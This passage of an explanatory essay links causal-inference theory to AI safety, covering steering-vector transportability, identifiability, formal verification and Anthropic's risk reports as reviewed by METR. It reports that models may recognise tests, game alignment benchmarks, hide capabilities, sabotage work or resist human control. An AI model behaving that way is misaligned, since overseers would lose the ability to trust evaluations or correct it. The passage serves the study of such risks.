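Suppose the steered model refuses 95 per cent of plain requests and 40 per cent of fictional ones. If 90 per cent of laboratory requests are plain, it refuses 89.5 per cent overall. If only 30 per cent are plain in deployment, the formula predicts that the refusal rate will fall to 56.5 per cent, which researchers could have calculated before deploying the model.

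If S also had an arrow to Y, steering might work differently in deployment even on requests of the same form. This could happen, for example, if the developer had moved the vector to a newer model. The laboratory results would then not be enough to determine the refusal rate, and the developer would need data from the new model or a further assumption.

When an effect doesn't transport exactly, researchers may still be able to bound it. If the laboratory had tested only plain requests, the refusal rate in deployment could be anywhere from 28.5 to 98.5 per cent, depending on how the model handled fiction. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* derives similar bounds from data from other environments and uses them to rule out actions that can't be the best. Its performance guarantee requires the bounds to be valid.

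Joshi and colleagues have not yet shown that this theory can predict where a steering vector or an edit will fail. They call failures of model editing "predictable consequences of unexamined transportability assumptions" and cite earlier work in which edited facts reverted when researchers paraphrased the prompt. But they list predicting such failures before making an edit as an open research question.

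Choosing Z is difficult. The network has the same weights in the laboratory and in deployment, so if Z were the complete prompt, S would not need an arrow to Y. But the formula would then require measuring the effect of steering on every prompt users might send. Researchers instead have to group prompts coarsely enough to test each group, but finely enough that results for a group still hold in deployment. Someone who edits a fact and groups prompts by the fact they ask about will predict that the edit survives paraphrasing. When it doesn't, the grouping was wrong, though the formula is still correct. Researchers have to draw the diagram themselves before they can use transportability to identify what to measure.

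Changes to a model that each pass their tests may still fail when a developer combines them. Joshi and colleagues note that model edits do not compose, whereas task vectors, the weight differences produced by fine-tuning, can be added together.

### A theorem from level 1 data

Sparse shift autoencoders, introduced in 2025 by some of the same researchers, show how much assumptions can add to level 1 data. They learn features from the differences between the activations of paired texts, rather than from individual activations as ordinary sparse autoencoders do.

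Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. A change in sentiment adds a multiple of (2, 1) to it, and a change in topic adds a multiple of (1, 3). Researchers don't know these directions and have no labels for the texts. They take many pairs of texts and subtract one activation from the other:

- Pairs that differ only in sentiment give differences such as (2, 1) and (−4, −2).
- Pairs that differ only in topic give differences such as (1, 3) and (2, 6).
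- Pairs that differ in both give mixtures such as (3, 4) and (5, 5).

With features along (2, 1) and (1, 3), the autoencoder needs only one feature to describe any pair that differs in one concept. With any other two directions, it would need both features for at least some of those pairs. The penalty on using many features therefore favours the true directions, provided that enough pairs differ in one concept and the mixtures vary.

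The theorem guarantees that, under its assumptions, the method recovers the concepts that vary in the data, though not their order or scale. The method needs no experiments on the network, but it can't separate concepts that always change together. It also assumes that concepts combine linearly in the activations, as they do in this example.

Without such assumptions, level 2 experiments can fail to rule out incompatible explanations, as happened with interchange interventions on the three-neuron network. So varied level 1 data with a suitable assumption can be more useful for recovering concepts than level 2 data without one. Still, recovering a concept doesn't establish that the model uses it, or that the model will behave well.

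### Does a method that works need a theorem?

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for what they call pragmatic interpretability. They want researchers to choose proxy tasks where success would mean progress towards an ultimate goal, and to judge methods by results on those tasks. They would not count improvement on internal measures, such as how sparse a set of features is, as progress in itself.

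Joshi and colleagues agree that such measures are weak evidence. They object that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They regard this as an identifiability requirement. If researchers know which assumption a result depends on, they can check that assumption before deployment and know what kind of failure to expect if it is false.

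Both sides have evidence. Researchers have used methods without identifiability theorems to teach grandmasters new chess concepts, induce refusals and detect sentiment. But probes and steering vectors have become unreliable on new kinds of input. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which probes built on sparse autoencoder features failed when the data changed.

Probes for Google's Gemini models are a good test case. In 2026, János Kramár, Nanda and colleagues reported on probes meant to detect people misusing the models for cyberattacks. Existing designs generalised poorly from short inputs to long ones. The team developed designs that worked better on long inputs, and found that broad generalisation also required varied training data. This work informed the probes Google deployed in Gemini.

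The original failure is the kind that Joshi and colleagues warn about. But the team found it by testing the probes under realistic changes, and improved the probes without first proving that they had identified a unique concept. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that extensive testing partly addresses reliability in deployment, and that their framework has not yet been validated by using it to predict failures in advance.

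Their requirement also seems too strong for some jobs. Suppose two explanations of a probe's success disagree about what it detects but predict the same alarms on every input it will meet. An overseer doesn't need to know which is right. Joshi and colleagues partly allow for this by matching the strength of identification to the task:

| Task | What the method must recover |
|---|---|
| Sorting inputs into two classes | Features up to a reversible linear mixing |
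| Steering | The group of dimensions that holds a concept |
| Editing knowledge | Each individual element |

The pragmatic approach works best when failures are common enough to find and correct. It offers less protection against failures that are very rare or that occur only when a model detects no sign of testing. An identifiability theorem could help in such cases if researchers could verify its assumptions, but that may be as hard as finding the failures.

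### What higher levels cost

Answering questions at higher levels can require more computation. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues, 2024) studies how hard it is to decide whether any structural causal model satisfies a given set of causal statements. A safety claim follows from stated assumptions if no model satisfies the assumptions but violates the claim, so the same kind of calculation can check whether it follows.

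The difficulty depends on what the statements may contain. A sum over 30 yes-or-no variables has more than a billion terms, but Σ notation fits it on one line. Allowing this shorthand lets short statements express much more.

| What the statements may contain | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums written out in full | NP | NP | NP |
| Sums using Σ | NP^PP | PSPACE | NEXP |
| Sums using Σ, and products | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ |

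For a problem in NP, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. NP^PP is the same, except that the computer also gets instant answers to certain counting problems. PSPACE problems need a manageable amount of memory but may take exponential time, and for NEXP problems even checking a solution may take exponential time. The class succ-∃ℝ contains all of these. The difficulty is the same at every level in all rows except the middle one, where it rises with each level if NP^PP, PSPACE and NEXP are different, as most computer scientists believe.

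These are worst-case results about reasoning over all possible causal models. When researchers know a network's weights and have saved its noise, rerunning it to answer a level 3 question takes about as much compute as a level 2 experiment.

Higher levels can also require more information. In an example from *The Causal Description Gap*, one master switch controls 100 lamps in row A. Each lamp in row B is on if the master switch is on and all the row A lamps connected to it are on. An observer sees only everything on or everything off, so they can't tell which of the 10,000 possible connections exist. If the wiring is random, the observer's chance of guessing all of it is at most 1 in 2^10,000, however long they watch. An experimenter can find every connection by turning off each row A lamp in turn. In the worst case, all 100 experiments are necessary.

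The information missing between levels 2 and 3 can also grow with the number of variables, as other examples in the same paper show.

Assumptions can sometimes replace the experiments. If the background factors are independent and every combination of values has some chance of occurring, knowing the causal graph reduces the information missing between levels 1 and 2 to a constant, no matter how many variables there are.

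### Proofs that cover every input

Formal verification proves that a system has some property for every input in a specified set. The toy network from earlier computes h = 2x + 1 and s = 3h − 4, and refuses when s is positive. If x is anywhere from 1 to 2, then h is between 3 and 5 and s is between 5 and 11, so the network refuses on all of these infinitely many inputs. This is a full guarantee for that range, and it has no sampling error because it follows from the network's equations.

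Tracking ranges in this way can fail to prove a true statement. Suppose two activations both equal x, and the score is their difference plus 0.5. The score is always 0.5, so the network always refuses. But if x can be anything from 0 to 1 and a verifier tracks each activation's range separately, it can conclude only that the score is between −0.5 and 1.5. Exact methods avoid this problem but can take far longer. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that exact verification is NP-complete for networks with a common type of artificial neuron.

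It is also hard to state precisely what to prove about a language model. "Every x from 1 to 2" is a precise set of inputs, but nobody has an equally precise definition of every request for weapon instructions, in any language or disguise. A developer could try to prove that a model never outputs a particular sentence, but the model could still give the same instructions in other words.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out a broader approach with three parts: a world model that describes how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model must support level 2 queries because it has to predict the effects of actions. It must also support level 3 queries if the specification forbids making anyone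 worse off than they would otherwise have been.

The proof is only as reliable as the world model. Suppose a verifier proves that, according to the world model, a control system has at most a one in a million chance of causing an accident on any given day. If the model's probabilities can be wrong by up to 0.1 percentage points, the real chance could be as high as 0.1001 per cent, about a thousand times the proven figure. Engineers can describe a computer program almost exactly, so a proof about one can be very strong. A world model that includes how people respond to advice would have to rely on data and assumptions, which brings back the problems of rare failures and transportability.

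### What a present-day safety claim rests on

Developers of frontier language models currently argue for their safety with a mixture of tests, experience and judgement. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the argument that catastrophic risk from misaligned models is low consists of eight claims. For example, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour in general and has gone unnoticed is very unlikely. It supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment in four ways:

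- its experience with earlier models;
- its experience with adversarially designed training processes;
- an examination of how it trained the models in question;
- an assessment of those models' alignment.

This evidence comes from more than one level. Experience with earlier models is largely observational, while changing how a model is trained and seeing what happens is an intervention. Neither kind of evidence supports a claim about the current models unless it carries over to them. Anthropic says one limitation of the argument is that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. Another is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make the tests a poor guide to ordinary use.

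Anthropic relied on a similar step in 2025, when it argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic also applied this assessment to future models within a specified scope. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

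Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether more capable systems would resist human control or try to take over. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them.

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing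 from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reassuring result is weak evidence of safety if the method would have missed a higher risk, whether the evidence is associational, interventional or counterfactual. Suppose we think a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerously misaligned, and we run tests that every safe model would pass but that 90 per cent of dangerous models would pass too. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous is still about 9 per cent.

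In November, METR reviewed the section on AI systems that automate AI research, this time with extensive access to non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

That matters for the October review, because Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk of misalignment was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect whatever its aims, and developers can get evidence of this by testing its abilities, without knowing how the network works. But the argument weakens as models improve, so developers have to make it again for each new model,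 and at some point it will no longer hold.
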